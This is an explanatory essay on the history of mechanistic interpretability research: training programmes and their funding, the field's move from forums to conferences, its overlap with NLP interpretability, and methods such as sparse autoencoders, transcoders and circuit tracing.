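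The stated purpose of the two largest grants was to help talented people learn machine learning engineering so they could contribute to AI alignment in technical jobs. Neither description mentions interpretability. Open Philanthropy filed the 2025 grant under building capacity to deal with global catastrophic risks, and set no target for how many people should enter the field. If that grant paid for the three courses from spring 2025 to early 2026, which had 84 participants, it came to about $12,000 per participant.

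MATS also received money from Open Philanthropy. It thanked Open Philanthropy, DALHAP Investments and donors on the funding website Manifund for supporting its winter 2023–24 programme, which it said it couldn't have run without them. Another charity, AI Safety Support, offered the scholars stipends of $4,800 a month, based on a rate of $30 an hour. At that rate, ten weeks of full-time work would come to $12,000 per scholar, or about $750,000 for 63 scholars, not counting housing, offices and staff. MATS had lowered the rate from $40 after former scholars said they would have come for less, and used the saving to take about 18 more people.

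The US government supported the shared infrastructure through its National Science Foundation, which NDIF lists first among its backers.

The funders seem to have been paying for more AI safety researchers in general. The people who deliberately promoted mechanistic interpretability were mostly researchers such as Nanda and McDougall. Their teaching material was ready when the money arrived, which may partly explain why such a large share of the newcomers went into interpretability.

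### Would they have come anyway?

A programme's intake doesn't measure how many researchers it added, because some participants would have entered the field without it. The field also gains little when a former participant takes a job that somebody just as good would otherwise have filled.

In the winter of 2023–24, MATS asked its new scholars what they would most likely be doing if it didn't exist. Thirty-seven per cent said they would be doing alignment research, mostly without a mentor. Twenty-one per cent said they would be working on something else at a technology company, and 13 per cent said they would be taking classes. Judging by these answers, MATS drew some people into AI safety but also took in many who were already in the field.

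A survey of former scholars from the first four MATS programmes, reported in 2024, points to a larger effect. MATS found that 68 per cent of respondents had published alignment research, most commonly as a post on the online forum LessWrong. Asked about these publications, 78 per cent said theirs "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without MATS. The combined figure is hard to interpret, because someone who answered "possibly" may have thought they would quite likely have published anyway. Thirty per cent said they would have taken part without any stipend, and people that determined might well have found another way into the field. However, they answered after the programme, when they already knew how useful it had been to them.

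Of some 157 former MATS scholars, 72 (46 per cent) replied to a survey, and about 35 of those had jobs or internships in alignment. The share among all former scholars could be anywhere from 22 to 76 per cent, depending on how many of those who didn't reply had such work. MATS later reported that 80 per cent of its pre-2025 scholars were working on AI safety or security, a broader category than alignment. Its review of a follow-on programme in 2024 found no clear case of a scholar who had planned to join a leading AI company and succeeded, although most had hoped to join one.

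In a further survey in 2025, MATS asked former scholars how the programme had helped them. The most common answers were better research or technical skills (32 mentions) and a stronger CV (30), followed by professional connections and a reference from a mentor. Better skills raise the field's output. A stronger CV or a good reference may mainly help one candidate get a job ahead of another, though it can also help employers find the right person faster.

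All of these figures come from people who were accepted. A fairer test would compare applicants just above the cut-off with those just below it. MATS (2026), the programme's internal analysis of its selection process, suggests that this comparison would work well. In three cohorts, scores on a coding test helped predict who got in but had almost no relation to how mentors later rated them. The whole application explained at most about a quarter of the variation in those ratings. Mentors only rated the people they had accepted, most of whom had done well in selection, so the application probably predicts performance better across all applicants than these results suggest. Near the cut-off, though, the last person accepted and the first person rejected can't have differed much.

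Neither MATS nor ARENA has published such a comparison. It would measure the effect only on borderline candidates, whereas a few exceptional people may account for much of a programme's value. Those people are also the most likely to succeed without help.

Some rejected applicants try again. About 26 per cent of applicants for summer 2026 had applied before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* This group doesn't include rejected applicants who had already found another way into the field or left for good.

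On this evidence, the programmes probably brought people into research sooner and better prepared, but increased the number of researchers by much less than the number of people they admitted. Ryan Kidd of MATS has defended focusing more on speeding people up than on persuading them to work on AI safety, arguing that training a researcher takes a long time and often requires an apprenticeship. The programmes may have had more influence on which part of AI safety people chose than on whether they entered the field, since changing topic is easier than changing career, but this hasn't been tested directly either.

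### The time of mentors

More people can use the same software and written guides with almost no extra work by anyone else, but mentoring takes up someone's time. If the number of newcomers doubles and the number of experienced researchers stays the same, each newcomer gets half the attention, or the experienced researchers do less of their own work.

In the winter of 2023–24, 95 per cent of the mentors MATS surveyed said that an additional scholar would take time from their own projects, and 20 per cent said it would also take time from their other scholars. Fewer mentors than expected found that mentoring had advanced their own research agenda. However, MATS couldn't afford as many scholars as its mentors wanted, so most mentors were limited by funding before they ran out of time.

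The number of scholars per mentor at MATS then fell from four in the summer of 2023 to 2.7 the following winter and about 1.2 in 2026, when roughly 100 mentors took about 120 people. The programme therefore grew by adding mentors, although the later ones may each have given less time. These figures cover all of AI safety. Between the winter of 2023–24 and the summer of 2026, applications rose about fivefold while places only doubled, so the share of applicants admitted fell from 15 to about 5 per cent.

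Nanda's group stayed about the same size. He took 30 trainees and kept 10 in the winter of 2023–24, and two years later he planned to take about 32 and keep eight. He meets the eight scholars in pairs for an hour and a half a week, which comes to 72 hours over the 12 weeks. Nanda reported that all his recent scholars had published their work at a top conference, so those hours contributed to about four papers. He couldn't have written four papers alone in that time, and most of his scholars would probably have struggled without him, since five of the eight in the previous cohort had started with little experience of mechanistic interpretability.

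This is some of the better evidence of complementarity in the field, although the 72 hours exclude time spent on selection, the five weeks online and messages between meetings. It also suggests that returns could fall if newcomers arrive faster than mentors, because an additional junior researcher adds much more when an experienced one can spare an hour and a half a week.

MATS eased the problem a little by hiring research managers, who meet scholars weekly and take over tasks such as planning and keeping projects on schedule. In early 2024 the typical mentor thought this had saved them only four hours over the whole programme. A more lasting solution is for trainees to become mentors. Bloom has mentored at LASR Labs, another research programme in London. Arthur Conmy, a former scholar of Nanda's, leads a team under Nanda at Google DeepMind and lectured at ARENA in January 2026.

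But mentors take years to train, and demand for them has grown faster than supply. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders across AI safety. It concluded that organisations were short of senior researchers who could supervise junior ones, and that this shortage was keeping promising candidates out.

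## 2023 to 2024: from blogs and forums to academic conferences

Until about the middle of 2023, someone who finished one of these courses would have found little of the field's research in journals or conference proceedings. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe researchers sharing their work on blogs, on the forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in Discord and Slack chat groups, and at invitation-only workshops. Over the next year or so, the field moved towards academic conferences, where its researchers met an older community that had been studying the internals of language models since 2016.

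### Why people posted in the same few places

A *coordination point* is a place or problem that people choose because they expect others to choose it. Suppose 20 researchers each have time to follow one website. If they all pick the same one, every post can reach the other 19, but if they spread evenly over four websites, a post can reach only four others. A researcher who moves alone to a better website loses all 19 readers, so the group may stay where it is even if nobody thinks the website is ideal.

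Complementarity depends on the number of websites growing more slowly than the number of researchers. If both grew at the same rate, a result would reach no more people in a field of 1,000 than in a field of 20.

The Circuits thread in Distill and its successor at Anthropic, the Transformer Circuits thread, probably did the most to coordinate the field. People in the field could assume that others had read these articles, so they could mention induction heads or superposition without explaining either. The threads also drew people to the same problems. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that work from Anthropic often becomes a focus for everyone else, as happened with sparse autoencoders after 2023.

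Both threads were websites, so their figures could be interactive. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, for example, a reader can point at a word and see which words each attention head attends to. A printed page can show only a few cases that the researchers picked.

Researchers could post much rougher work on the forums. Neel Nanda could post his weekend reanalysis of Othello-GPT after trying it on a few examples, and leave thorough tests to a later paper. People also reported failures. Nanda's reading list, *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2*, includes his own team's attempt to work out how a model stores facts, with the comment "Unfortunately, we failed". Knowing this could save another team months of work, but journals rarely publish such reports.

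Replies to a forum post often come within days. Researchers who submitted to the field's first academic workshop, in 2024, waited 25 days after the deadline for a decision and another month to present their work, which is quick by academic standards. Chat servers have also helped researchers find collaborators. For example, participants in *Mechanistic Interpretability Hackathon 4*, a weekend event in June 2026, could form their teams on one.

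### What the forums cost

Nobody has to check a forum post, so readers may correct a serious mistake within hours or not at all, depending on who happens to see the post.

Work on forums was also very hard for outsiders to find. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched Web of Science, a database of academic publications, for "mechanistic interpretability". They found 3 papers from 2022, 9 from 2023 and 23 from 2024, compared with 1,963 for "explainable artificial intelligence" in 2024. Yet the 2024 workshop alone accepted 93 papers. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka attribute the gap partly to blogs and forums, which the database doesn't cover, and partly to researchers who did such work without using the term. Their search of PubMed, a medical database, instead overcounted the field, because most of the results concerned mechanisms in the body.

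Some people in AI safety thought researchers shouldn't publish at all. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that these people argued publication would help others build more capable and more dangerous systems, though other members of the same community wanted closer contact with academics. Holding results back would also have limited complementarity, because only people already in the right chat group could have built on them.

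### NLP interpretability from 2016

The older community worked in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Its researchers published studies of linguistic structure in neural networks as early as 2016, before the transformer existed.

Many of them used probes, the small classifiers that the Othello team later trained to read a board position. A linguist might train a probe to tell from a network's activations whether a word is a noun or a verb. *Understanding AI from the Inside* places the high point of this work between 2016 and 2019, when researchers built a large catalogue of the information present in activations.

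Researchers also learned how probes can mislead. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed giving each word an arbitrary label and training the same probe to predict it. Suppose a probe scores 97 per cent at identifying nouns and verbs and 92 per cent on the arbitrary labels. The network can't have stored labels invented after it was trained, so the probe must be good at memorising words. Its 97 per cent is therefore weak evidence about the network. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues tested whether a model uses the information a probe finds by removing that information from the model's activations and checking whether its predictions changed.

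Transformers gave researchers attention patterns to study as well. By 2019 several teams had found links between attention and grammar in Google's language model BERT. Others objected that attention patterns may not explain a model's output, and critics had earlier raised a similar objection to saliency maps.

This community had its own coordination points, most of them run by the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). The first BlackboxNLP workshop, in 2018, immediately became one of the most popular at any ACL conference. In 2020, ACL gave "Interpretability and Analysis" its own track at the main conference. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) found that the number of papers in that area at ACL and EMNLP, another leading NLP conference, rose from 90 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, the fastest growth of any track they compared.

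They estimated that most citations to these papers came from outside the area. They also surveyed 138 people in NLP, and 60 per cent of those who didn't work on interpretability said it had given them research ideas. Other researchers evidently found these results useful, which makes it a greater loss that the newcomers overlooked them.

Academics and forum writers each had reason to stay where their own readers were. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that people on the forums may have mistaken the academics' absence for a lack of interest, when many academics didn't know about the forums.

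### Complaints about rediscovery

The newcomers began to publish at academic conferences, and NLP researchers complained on social media that the newcomers were presenting known methods as new. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote in 2023 that one paper "fails to engage with a large body of work on these topics". Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Popular guides had made such oversights likely, since their reading lists on language models often began with work from 2021 or 2022.

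Nanda's guide to the field traced activation patching to ROME, a 2022 paper on editing the facts stored in a language model. But Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that teams led by Jesse Vig and Atticus Geiger had already applied it to neural networks in 2020.

Vig's team took it from *causal mediation analysis*, a method for separating the routes by which a cause has its effect. A medical researcher might ask how much of a drug's effect on heart attacks comes from lowering blood pressure. In a neural network, the cause is a change to the input, and the go-between, called the mediator, is a neuron or an attention head. Let Z(x) be the mediator's normal value on input x, and let Y(x, z) be the model's output on x when a researcher sets the mediator to z. Changing the input from x to x′ has this indirect effect through the mediator:

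Y(x, Z(x′)) − Y(x, Z(x))

The input stays at x, and only the mediator behaves as if it had changed. (Vig's team expressed the effect as a proportion instead of a difference.)

In the newer form, as Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe it, a researcher runs the model on a corrupted sentence that spoils the answer, but restores one component's activation from a clean run. If x is the clean sentence and x′ the corrupted one, the change in the output is

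Y(x′, Z(x)) − Y(x′, Z(x′))

This is the first formula with the two sentences swapped. Suppose Mary leads John by 3.5 points on the clean sentence and has no lead on the corrupted one, and restoring one head brings the lead back to 1.4 points. The head's indirect effect is then 1.4 points, or 40 per cent of the original lead. The two versions can give different figures for the same head because the rest of the model is processing a different sentence. But anyone who knew one version could have learned the other with little help.

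Some newcomers did know the earlier work. Wang and colleagues, for example, had built on Vig's method to develop path patching. When two groups invent the same method separately, the second group's work isn't entirely wasted if that group finds new uses for the method.

According to Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, the newcomers mainly replied that their detailed accounts of mechanisms gave deeper insight into how models behave. Nanda's guide says, less precisely, that the field "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste.

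Saphra and Wiegreffe concede that the newcomers made real advances. Earlier researchers had described individual attention heads with predictable patterns, while the work on induction heads explained how two heads work together. The newcomers also more often checked their claims about attention by intervening in the model. But these advances don't explain why the earlier literature went unread.

### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

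By 2024 it was hard to say what made research mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses of the word. The last column of the table shows how each applies to a hypothetical 2018 paper in which computational linguists use a probe to find parts of speech in a network's activations.

| Meaning | What it covers | Would it cover the 2018 paper? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network | No, because a probe alone shows only a correlation |
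| Broad technical | Any research that describes a network's internals | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | Any research from the mechanistic interpretability community | No, because its authors belong to the NLP community |
| Broad cultural | Any research on interpreting AI, especially language models | Yes |

Nanda's guide shows how awkward the boundary of mechanistic interpretability had become. Nanda counted activation patching as mechanistic but left out ROME, the paper he credited with the method. Andreas suspected that the word "mechanistic" mainly described "the authors' social network".

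Some researchers want a stricter technical definition that would require a complete causal path from the model's input to its output. Most of the field's early work would not meet it, including the standard account of induction heads, which covers only part of the path.

### The move to conferences

The first academic workshop on mechanistic interpretability took place in Vienna on 27 July 2024, at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Nanda, one of the organisers, advertised it on the Alignment Forum, which the field already used to coordinate. In his post, *Mechanistic interpretability workshop happening at ICML 2024*, he called the workshop "a lagging indicator of mech interp gaining legitimacy as an academic field".

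According to ICML, the organisers of its 2024 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop thought that industry and academia were still working in "relatively disparate circles", with slightly different notation and terminology. The programme included Chris Olah as a speaker and Naomi Saphra as a panellist. The organisers kept some of the forums' openness by inviting negative results, software and tutorials. Review was stricter than on a forum because reviewers didn't know who had written each paper, although they didn't have to read the appendices. Saarland University's *Top Paper Prize at the ICML 2024 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (2024) reports that one of the prizes went to a team that included Michael Hahn, for a method of reading information from activations.

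The New England Mechanistic Interpretability workshop (NEMI) also began in 2024. Its second meeting was at Northeastern University in August 2025. The third, in August 2026, received over 100 submissions and had nearly 300 attendees, some from Britain and the Netherlands, according to Boston University's *BU Hosts The 3rd New England Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (2026). The term "mechanistic interpretability" had meanwhile returned to computer vision, where Olah first used it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision*, by Rott Shaham, Gandelsman and colleagues, lists a 2025 workshop at CVPR, the main computer vision conference.

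The ICML workshop's direct successor took place in 2025 at NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference. It drew more than 600 people, according to *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for a third meeting at ICML in 2026. The proposal was one of 44 that Neu and Paquette chose from 247, as they explain in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* (2026). About 70 proposals had met their standards, and they chose among those partly by taste and with a varied programme in mind.

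These figures count different things (accepted papers, submissions and attendees), so they don't measure the growth of research output. Workshop papers also needn't be new work. The 2026 workshop welcomed papers that the main conference had already accepted, as well as papers under review at NeurIPS (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, 2026), so one result could appear in several counts.

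Counts of full conference papers depend on how mechanistic interpretability is defined. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts 100 mechanistic interpretability papers across three venues in 2025 and reports 3.7-fold growth, which implies a starting figure of about 27. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 617 papers on explaining AI from 2023 and 2024, drawn from ICML, NeurIPS and a third large machine learning conference, ICLR. The model assigned 19 per cent of them, or about 117, to mechanistic interpretability. The two studies may cover different venues, but they probably also defined the field differently.

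Publishing at large conferences made the research easier for outsiders to find but scattered it among thousands of other papers, far more than a forum reader would have had to sift through in 2022. To keep track of it, Alice Rigg skimmed the titles of about 4,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2025 and shared a spreadsheet of the relevant ones.

### A wider pool of results or a wider name?

Bringing the two communities together makes researchers more productive only if they use each other's work, and there are some signs that they do. Researchers from both communities can test their methods on *MIB*, the benchmark for interpretability methods, which has 23 authors, including Belinkov, Geiger and Wiegreffe. BlackboxNLP's *Accepted Papers* list for 2025 includes a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, a method that the newcomers had made popular, so the NLP community was also building tools for the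 newcomers' work.

The people who run the meetings now know both literatures. NeurIPS lists Wiegreffe, Geiger and Nanda as organisers of the 2025 workshop, along with Julius Adebayo, who led the sanity checks on saliency maps. An organiser or reviewer who has read the older work can tell an author that a method already exists. This may be the merger's most useful contribution to productivity, though no count measures it.

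At a BlackboxNLP panel in 2023, Nanda conceded that the newcomers were engaging with general machine learning conferences but not with specialised NLP venues. One deterrent was ACL's policy on preprints, papers that authors post online before publication. ACL relaxed the policy in 2024.

The term "mechanistic interpretability" has broadened to cover nearly all interpretability research. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) at NeurIPS called for any work that advances "our ability to use the internal states of neural networks to understand them", which is the broad technical meaning of the term. For 2026, NEMI invited work on all aspects of interpretability, including probes and feature attribution. Feature attribution includes saliency maps, which Olah had meant the term to exclude.

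Saphra and Wiegreffe give practical reasons for academics to call their work mechanistic interpretability: charities had granted millions of dollars for it, students wanted to work on it, and at some universities there was free pizza. Calling a probing study mechanistic can make the field look larger without making the study more useful.

Shared meetings also don't ensure that researchers can build on each other's results. Of the papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues examined, 77 per cent proposed a new method and only 11 per cent formally defined what an explanation should achieve. They argue that this makes results hard to compare or accumulate. The percentages are approximate because they come from a language model whose answers matched those of human readers on 88 per cent of a sample of only 25. They also criticise only methods meant to help users, and exempt research on model internals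 done mainly for scientific understanding. But people in NLP surveyed by Mosbach and colleagues made a similar complaint, that interpretability research lacked unification.

A better test would be to measure how often each community cites the other's methods, as Mosbach and colleagues did for conference tracks, and whether that share has risen since 2023. No such count seems to exist. The joint benchmark and mixed committees make it likely that the merger widened the pool of usable results, but probably by much less than workshop attendance suggests, since many attendees had been studying the same models for years under another name.

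## Late 2023 to 2025: sparse autoencoders become the common method

While the field was moving towards conferences, many of its researchers took up the same method, the sparse autoencoder. *Toy Models of Superposition* had argued that a network stores its features in overlapping directions, and sparse autoencoders offered a way to find those directions.

Anthropic's team first tried to train models without superposition, but the neurons still had several meanings. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) explain why, using a network with a single neuron that is either on or off. One of four equally common features is always present, and each predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires only for the first feature, the network predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise gives equal probability to three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3,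 or 0.82. If it fires for two of the features, the network always gives equal probability to two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings. Because of this, the team turned to searching the activations of ordinary models.

### From activations to features

A researcher runs a language model on a large amount of text and records the activations at one point in the network, such as the residual stream halfway through. Each token yields a list x of, say, 512 numbers. The researcher then trains a second, much simpler network on these lists, leaving the language model unchanged. Its first half, the encoder, turns x into a longer list f, with one number for each of perhaps 4,096 features:

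f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild x from f:

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Each column of W_d is one feature's direction, and the matching number in f is that feature's activation. With so many features to spare, the network could rebuild x in countless ways, most of them meaningless. The training loss therefore includes a charge for using features:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

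The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between x and x̂. The second is λ, which the researcher chooses, times the sum of all m feature activations, none of which can be negative. A larger λ leaves fewer features active on each token. The directions must have a fixed length, because otherwise training could reduce the second part by shrinking every activation and lengthening the directions to match, without making fewer features active.

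For a small example, suppose x is (3, 4.2) and the autoencoder has three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8).

| Active features | Reconstruction | Error | Sum of activations | Loss at λ = 1 | Loss at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third at 5 | (3, 4) | 0.04 | 5.0 | 5.04 | 0.54 |
| Third at 5, second at 0.2 | (3, 4.2) | 0 | 5.2 | 5.20 | 0.52 |
| First at 3, second at 4.2 | (3, 4.2) | 0 | 7.2 | 7.20 | 0.72 |

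At λ = 1, the best of these options is to use one feature and accept a small error. At λ = 0.1, adding a second feature to remove the error gives a lower total loss. Because of the penalty, training also tends to understate how strongly features are present. At λ = 1, for example, lowering the third feature's activation from 5 to 4.5 raises the error to 0.45 but cuts the total loss to 4.95.

More powerful methods than sparse autoencoders already existed for finding directions. Bricken and colleagues tried several, but worried that these methods might find features in the activations that the language model itself could not pick out. An autoencoder's encoder works roughly like one of the model's own layers of neurons, so the model could probably pick out any feature the encoder can.

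### Two papers in autumn 2023

The idea of describing data with a few entries from a large dictionary dates to at least the 1990s. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge applied it to superposition in a 2022 post on the AI Alignment Forum. Sharkey then joined a follow-up project, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), which trained autoencoders on Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open language models. In the main comparison, the autoencoders had twice as many features as the residual stream had dimensions.

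To judge whether the features made sense, they used a procedure OpenAI researchers had published earlier that year. GPT-4 read passages that activated a feature and wrote a description of it. A language model then used the description to predict the feature's activations on other text. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Among the first five features in one layer, one described as the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55, while one described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, slightly worse than chance.

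On average, the features in early layers scored well above random directions, single dimensions of the residual stream and the directions found by two standard statistical methods. The advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last. Cunningham and colleagues thought the scoring method might have caused part of this decline, because later features are often easiest to explain by their effect on the output, and GPT-4 wasn't shown that effect.

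They also used the task of choosing between two names, as in the sentence about Mary and John. Patching a few autoencoder features changed the model's answer more effectively than patching the same number of directions from one of the statistical methods. To choose which features to patch, they used a circuit-finding algorithm that Arthur Conmy and colleagues had published that year. The five researchers had drawn on the superposition hypothesis, Sharkey's first experiments, OpenAI's scoring procedure, a task from Redwood Research and Conmy's algorithm. Developing all of these themselves would have taken far longer, and most of them hadn't existed two years before.

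A few weeks later, on 4 October 2023, Bricken and colleagues published their results. They studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, one of which responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on eight billion samples of the neurons' activations, and examined one with 4,096 features most closely.

They looked for a single number to measure whether an autoencoder was working but found no satisfactory one. Some features corresponded to obvious sets of tokens, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences, and for these they could calculate how reliably the right tokens were present. For most features they relied on reading examples and on automated scoring. They also put browsable pages for 90 autoencoders online, so sceptical readers could look up features that the paper didn't mention, and added an appendix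 of advice on training one.

### Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

A one-layer model is far simpler than the models people use, and nobody knew whether the method would work on a large model. In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues reported in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that it did. They trained autoencoders with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was then selling. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65 per cent of the variation in the activations.

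The team tested selected features by asking a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate how well passages matched each feature's description. Passages that strongly activated a feature nearly always matched it. But the team had picked features that were easy to interpret, so these ratings are weak evidence about typical features.

The researchers also ran a harder test by changing the features' activations. When they held a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its normal maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Another feature activated on a misspelled variable in three programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in English prose. When they increased its activation on correct code, Claude produced a false error message. In both cases, the feature's effect matched the description based on what activated it.

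The list of features was clearly incomplete. Claude could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of them, even in the largest autoencoder. About 65 per cent of that autoencoder's features were "dead", meaning they didn't activate on any of ten million tokens.

In June, OpenAI released *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, in which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on activations from GPT-4. They replaced the penalty on activations with TopK, a rule that keeps only the k strongest features on each token. This sets the number of active features directly and removes the penalty's pressure to shrink their activations. They also changed the initial weights and added a loss term to reactivate dead features, and only 7 per cent of features ended up dead.

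Gao and colleagues used several measures of quality, most of which improved as autoencoders got larger. They checked whether any single feature could do each of 61 classification tasks, whether a simple text pattern could predict when a feature was active, and whether removing a feature affected only a few of the model's predictions. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power. The same autoencoder scored 98.2 per cent on an older measure, which compares the damage to the model's predictions with the damage from setting all the activations to zero. Setting them to zero harms the predictions so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

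Both language models and the first autoencoders are now long out of date. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 138 studies published up to October 2026. By then people were using the method to improve document search, detect unsupported answers, control which language a model writes in and study speech and images, but they still disagreed about what the features are. Larger autoencoders split features into narrower ones, as when a San Francisco feature in Anthropic's smallest autoencoder became eleven in its largest. A narrow feature can also replace a broader one in some cases. For example, a feature for cities might not activate on "Paris" because a Paris feature already carries that information, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model hadn't recognized a city.

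The results also depend heavily on settings that researchers have to guess. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an artificial test with 128 known features. A TopK autoencoder recovered 98.4 per cent of them when 20 could be active at once, but only 23.4 per cent when 50 could. Nobody knows the right number for a real model. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend sparse autoencoders mainly for exploring a model without a fixed target, and advise people who already know what they are looking for to start with an ordinary probe.

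### Autoencoders that anyone could download

Few researchers could train autoencoders with millions of features, and hardly anyone outside Anthropic and OpenAI could see the activations of Claude or GPT-4. Shared resources let others use the method on smaller models. OpenAI released its code and a set of autoencoders for GPT-2 small. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, also from 2024, is a much larger collection for its open Gemma 2 models. SAELens, a library that Joseph Bloom started, lets people load such autoencoders or train new ones. SAEBench, which Adam Karvonen and colleagues published in 2025, runs the same tests on different autoencoders.

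Neuronpedia, a website run by Decode Research, has a page for each feature with passages that activate it. OpenAI's Microscope had served a similar purpose for the neurons of InceptionV1.

A trained autoencoder saves other teams work, as a software library does, but it goes out of date faster. TransformerLens needs only a conversion for each new model, while an autoencoder trained on Gemma 2 has to be replaced by a new one if researchers want to study an unrelated model. Researchers therefore have a reason to keep studying a model that already has autoencoders, even after better models appear.

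### Transcoders and circuit tracing

A sparse autoencoder identifies the features present at one point in a model, but not how the model computes later features from earlier ones. A *transcoder* helps show this. It predicts the output of a layer of neurons from the layer's input, using a sparse set of features in between, so it can replace the layer. Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Neel Nanda used transcoders to find circuits in 2024.

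Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea at Anthropic. In their version, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. If f₁ is the list of active features at layer 1, and so on, the predicted output of layer 3 is

ŷ₃ = W₁→₃ f₁ + W₂→₃ f₂ + W₃→₃ f₃

They replaced all the neurons in an 18-layer language model this way. The replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of test prompts, which excluded prompts that the original got wrong or that were very easy for it.

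That isn't accurate enough to explain a particular answer, so for each prompt they studied, the researchers added the replacement's errors back in as separate terms and held the attention patterns fixed. The output then matches the original model's exactly, and each feature's input is a simple sum. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 1.5 to a feature for saying "Austin", so it contributes 6. If a "Dallas" feature contributes another 2 directly, the total is 8, and three-quarters of it comes through the "Texas" feature. An *attribution graph* is a diagram of all these contributions. The full graph can have millions of connections, so a program removes the less important parts. This typically cuts the number of features and other nodes to a tenth while still accounting for about 80 per cent of the behaviour.

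In one example, the 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph had three main paths, starting from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word activated features for writing its first letter in the right position, and these activated others for writing "DAG". Other features represented being partway through an acronym beginning with N. The word "National" seemed to have almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspected that it mainly affected which words the attention heads attended to, which the graph treats as fixed and can't explain.

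The replacement model can produce the right answer by a different route from the original, so the researchers checked their graphs by changing features in the original model and seeing whether other features responded as predicted, which they generally did. According to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a summary of the paper, only about 25 per cent of prompts gave satisfying insight, so the published examples are a selection of the successes.

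Anthropic released an open-source library for circuit tracing on 29 May 2025, two months after the paper. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote the library while on the company's fellowship programme, and Decode Research added it to its website, Neuronpedia. The graphs for Gemma, a Google model, applied Anthropic's method using transcoders from Google's Gemma Scope.

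Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues reviewed what followed in *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), written with people from four other organisations. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, had released a second library, and the company Goodfire had built its own version. Given the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", Gemma-2-2B activated features for Texas and then for saying "Austin", although some paths ran straight from Dallas to Austin. Neuronpedia's users had made more than 7,000 graphs, but it isn't known how many of them people learned from.

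The review also found that the method can hide structure. Other researchers had evidence that language models place numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry, a little like the clock in the modular addition network, but the graphs showed what looked like a lookup table, with separate features for different combinations of numbers. Each graph also covers only one prompt, such as adding 57 and 39, so finding a general method of addition means comparing many graphs by hand.

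### Steps forward and small variants

Nobody seems to have counted the papers that followed in the first year. Lamsiyah and colleagues included 1 study from 2023, 18 from 2024, 53 from 2025 and 66 from 2026 in their review, but they warn against reading these figures as a growth curve. They chose studies to suit the review and usually dated them by formal publication, which can come a year after a paper first appears online.

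The time between a result and its reuse is easier to establish:

| Result | Reused in | Approximate lag | Same team? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Toy Models of Superposition* | Sharkey's first autoencoders | under 4 months | No |
| Autoencoders for a one-layer model | Autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet | 8 months | Yes |
| Anthropic's definition of a dead feature | OpenAI's study of GPT-4 | under 6 weeks | No |
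| Dunefsky's transcoder circuits | Anthropic's circuit tracing | 9 months | No |
| Anthropic's circuit tracing | The free library | 2 months | Partly |

These lags are short compared with the four years between the first paper on curve detectors and the paper that found the missing detectors. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the core logic of their graphs is "essentially the same" as Dunefsky's, so they did not have to work it out from scratch. People also carried ideas between groups. Hoagy Cunningham had worked on the Pythia autoencoders partly through MATS, and eight months later he was a co-author of Anthropic's study of Claude, as was Callum McDougall, who had founded ARENA.

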